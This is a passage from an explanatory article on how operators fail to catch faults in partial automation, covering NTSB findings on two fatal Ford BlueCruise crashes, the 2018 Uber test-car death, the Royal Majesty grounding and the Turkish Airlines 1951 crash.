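- **Last 0.2 seconds.** It requested a collision warning. The data do not show whether the warning reached the driver.

The same computer saved a small, grainy camera image one second before impact. A person can make out the Elantra about 100 feet away, with someone standing beside it. The camera software never identified a threat, and the NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from the radar alone.

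Cruise control can't brake for a car that the sensors have not detected, so the 65 mph rule may have made no difference in Philadelphia. Nobody can tell whether it did in San Antonio, because that car's BlueCruise computer saved nothing about the crash, and investigators could not establish why. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it and the rule may have stopped the car from slowing. Other recorders show only that emergency braking was switched on and never triggered.

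### How much time the drivers had

The road in San Antonio was straight and lit. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 109.6 feet per second, so the driver had a clear line of sight for

1,300 / 109.6 = 11.9 seconds

This overstates the time he had to recognise the danger, because a driver can see a car long before seeing that it has stopped. In light traffic at night, people expect the cars ahead to be moving. The NTSB considers looming, the growth of the car's image, to have been the main visual cue that the Honda was not. For a car of width W at distance D, approached at speed v, the visual angle grows at about

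W × v / D²

Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer estimated in the 1990s that people notice this growth once it reaches about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide and an approach speed of 33.4 metres per second, that happens at about 140 metres, just over four seconds before impact. A driver who then took 1.5 seconds to react would have 90 metres left, and hard braking from that speed takes about 70. An attentive driver could therefore still have stopped, but with much less time to spare than 12 seconds suggests. The NTSB also concluded that the driver had time to act.

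Flashing hazard lights on the Honda would have given the Ford's driver more time, but it is still uncertain whether they were flashing before the crash. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had steered around the Honda, and she said its tail and hazard lights were off. The NTSB repeated her statement in its preliminary account, but the final report partly contradicts it. Police video shows the tail lights on and a hazard light flashing after the crash. A stretched filament in one bulb also shows that a brake or parking light was on at impact, because a filament stretches this way only if it is hot when the jolt comes.

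In Philadelphia, the curve and crest of the road limited the view, and the Genesis may have blocked part of the rest. At the 45 mph speed limit, the car would have taken 7.9 seconds to cover the same 524 feet, instead of five. It would also have been below the speed at which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles.

### A distraction timer that a glance could reset

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The driver monitoring camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

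| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The system classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It gives an alert after five seconds of continuous looking away, but any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds would never get an alert, despite watching the road only 4% of the time.

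The driver had looked away for longer earlier, and received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and within his line of sight. The system gave no further alerts in the last five seconds, so he had presumably looked up, but he then went back to the screen. The alert worked as Ford designed it but did not keep his attention on the road. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

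Short glances are especially unreliable when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Anna Kosovicheva and two colleagues in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones.

The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, since his eyes had returned to the road every second or two.

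### Phone, alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia driver's gaze pointed forward throughout the last five seconds, and the monitor classified her as attentive with high confidence. However, an image from two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark rectangular object.

Investigators put another person in the same position in another Mach-E, holding a phone at the top of the wheel. The camera sits below that point and faces the driver, so it could not detect the phone. Each time the person looked at the phone, the system recorded a look through the windscreen. The NTSB calls phone use by the driver likely rather than certain, because investigators never obtained the driver's phone and its records show no call or text at the time of the crash.

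A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added back the 0.01 to 0.025 grams that a body typically eliminates per hour for each hour since the crash. This gave an estimated level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08 for presuming impairment. A later test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but could not show how recently she had used it.

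She was also driving 27 mph over the limit. Ford's speed-limiting version of cruise control could have reduced her speed, but BlueCruise did not require it to be on, and evidently it was off. Even when it is on, drivers can set it up to 20 mph above the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph past the roadworks.

Because this crash had so many other causes, it is weak evidence of how well people supervise partial automation. A driver who was drunk, speeding and looking at a phone might have hit the Elantra in any car. The San Antonio crash is better evidence. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, although Texas did not require a blood test, and he had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped.

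### The NTSB's findings and the response

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the Ford drivers' failure to respond, which it blamed on distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also on alcohol. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

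The NTSB was also not surprised that emergency braking performed poorly. When Ford built these cars, the leading safety organisations tested braking for stopped vehicles at no more than about 50 mph. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In an earlier study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

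The NTSB recommended that Ford:

- make its driver monitoring add up short glances away and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it
- time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away
- require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise
- restrict speeding according to the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring, better data recording and automatic crash notification in all new Level 2 cars. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds. It did not ask Ford to drop the 65 mph rule. Lower maximum speeds would mean fewer missed vehicles, without the extra false braking that a more sensitive system would cause.

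For its top ratings, the European crash-testing organisation Euro NCAP already expects stricter monitoring, with an alert after three seconds of looking away or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The three-second limit would have given the San Antonio driver his second alert two to five seconds earlier. Given how he responded to the actual alert, the two-second reset might have helped more.

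Ford said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Noble, *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*). This may be accurate, but the NTSB had criticised its design, not broken parts. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in "these incidents", although in the San Antonio crash the person who had been drinking was in the stationary car.

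Ford told Noble that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions work only if emergency braking is on. Neither driver had switched it off, so this requirement would not have prevented either crash. The NTSB also concluded that both crashes would have happened even with an updated BlueCruise, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*.

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations on 14 April and requested replies within 90 days, but it can't compel anyone to follow them. NHTSA, which can order a recall, opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis. After the NTSB's hearing, NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, CBT News reported. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system, which drivers will not have to supervise, in 2028.

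### A pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software, which was meant to do all the driving on the test route while an employee watched for mistakes. The software classified each object it detected and used the object's class and past movement to predict where it would go. Its developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

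The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later tried "bicycle". Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a series of new objects. It predicted no movement for objects classed as "other".

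With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because the software raised so many false alarms. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. Uber had designed the car to sound a warning and slow gently in that situation, instead of braking as hard as possible. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

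Throughout the trip, the operator had repeatedly looked down towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Tempe's police chief had at first said the crash would have been difficult to avoid in any mode, after seeing the car's video, in which the street looks much darker than it would to a person sitting there. Recordings can make a hazard look less visible than it was, as well as more visible.

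The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor operator supervision and a lack of protection against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Unlike the Philadelphia Ford, Uber's car had evidence several seconds before impact that its classifications were unreliable, because it repeatedly changed the class of the same object, including from vehicle to bicycle. A runtime monitor that checked for consistency over time could have flagged these changes, although its designers would need to know how often harmless objects also cause them.

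### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using satellite positions to correct for wind and current. The cable to the satellite antenna came loose within about an hour of departure.

The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position only from the ship's heading and speed. It chirped for about a second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" (solution) in small letters. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

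The 17-mile error built up over 34 hours, an average drift of half a mile per hour on a ship travelling at around 14 knots, which no officer could feel or see. This is an extreme case of the pattern found in the Leeds simulator, where gentler steering faults gave drivers more time but were harder to notice.

The ship had an alarm for navigation errors, which compared the satellite position with a separate dead-reckoning estimate. After the cable failed, both positions were calculated by dead reckoning from the same heading and speed, so they agreed. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the satellite receiver. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position throughout, and regularly comparing it with the satellite receiver would have revealed the error.

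More obvious cues appeared as the ship approached land. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes and saw a radar echo at about the right time and place. The echo came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer could not find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts then reported unexpected lights and finally blue and white water ahead.

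In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated navigation, poor training, poor system design and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The first mistake, misidentifying a buoy, seems much easier to excuse than the later ones, because the wrong buoy appeared where the right one should have been. That mistake also made the officers more confident in a position that was already wrong.

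### An airliner that prepared to land at 2,000 feet

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its autothrottle, which controlled engine power, was designed to reduce power to idle just before touchdown. It timed this using a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, and the autothrottle used the left one. When the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet, the left altimeter gave a reading of minus 8 feet and marked it as valid. The autothrottle went into its landing mode and cut the power to idle. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. These corrections helped to hide the fault, and Bainbridge had warned that automation could do this.

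The pilots had several cues. The word "RETARD" appeared on the display, the nose rose too high, and the speed dropped below the 144 knots they had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading began to flash. But the aircraft had joined the descent path late and from above, so it had to lose height and speed quickly, and the pilots would have expected idle power for a while. They were also still completing their landing checks.

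The pilots recognised the problem only when the stall warning went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took control and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back to idle. By the time the captain applied full power, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

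In its 2010 report, the Dutch Safety Board attributed the crash to a combination of the altimeter fault, the autothrottle's response, the awkward approach and the crew's actions. The Board found that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, because the approach was not yet stable, and that they did not carry out the stall recovery correctly.

On both this aircraft and the *Royal Majesty*, one component passed on a wrong value, which the next component used as if it were valid. Neither used learned perception. Engineers can prevent that failure with a simple rule, such as comparing the two altimeters before cutting the power, but there is no equally simple check on whether a camera has missed a stopped car.

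### Rescues that nobody investigates

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a system can fail in a certain way. For example, it is known from one log that a Mach-E could register no vehicle ahead while a stopped car was in view of its camera. Engineers can act on such a finding without knowing how common the problem is. To calculate a failure rate, they would need to know about the times when the operator stepped in.

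Investigators occasionally discover by chance that operators had caught earlier faults. Flight 1951's data recorder also covered the aircraft's flights before the fatal crash. On two of them, the same altimeter fault had triggered the same landing mode, and the pilots had noticed and landed safely. The Mountain View driver had also corrected his car twice before his fatal crash.

The miss rate in these records, one fault in three, is not a reliable estimate of how often operators miss faults. The records end with the crash, so they always contain at least one miss, and the number of rescues depends partly on how far back they go. A record with three faults that ended in a crash would look the same even if operators missed only one fault in 100.

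Investigators may not hear of fatal crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, and only because a state police officer had asked the NTSB whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla's cars transmit crash data that Ford's do not, which probably explains part of the gap.

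Without data on uneventful trips, it is also hard to know which details of a crash matter. Both Ford drivers had received a distraction alert in the 30 seconds before they crashed, but this would be much less remarkable if BlueCruise gave alerts as often as the Teslas in the month-long study gave attention reminders. Those came roughly every three miles. At 75 mph, that is one every two and a half minutes, so about one in five randomly chosen half-minutes would contain a reminder.

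The same problem affects the finding of overreliance. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB inferred overreliance from the driver's glances, the earlier alerts and his evident knowledge of the system. The inference is reasonable, but people also stare at navigation screens in cars without automation. To show that BlueCruise made the difference, researchers would have to compare how drivers use the same screen with and without BlueCruise.

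### Judging cues after the outcome is known

Investigators know the outcome, which can make a missed cue look more obvious than it was. In a 1991 study of a related effect in medicine, Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

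Accident investigators have more data than those anaesthetists did. Their calculations of sight lines and speeds do not depend on the outcome, but their choice of what to calculate can. In the San Antonio case, the Honda came into view 12 seconds before the crash, but the driver could have told from its growing image that it had stopped only an estimated four seconds or so before the crash. A reader who sees only the first figure will judge the driver more harshly.

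One safeguard would be to mix records from crashes with records from uneventful trips, stop each one a few seconds before the end, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome to pick out the dangerous ones. Some of the data may already exist. Ford's driver monitoring unit saves its last few seconds both in a crash and when a driver brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on, so it records some last-moment corrections, but not the gentle ones made by drivers who noticed the problem early. However, to read the data from the two crashed cars, the NTSB had to remove the units and get help from Ford, which used a tool that is not sold commercially.
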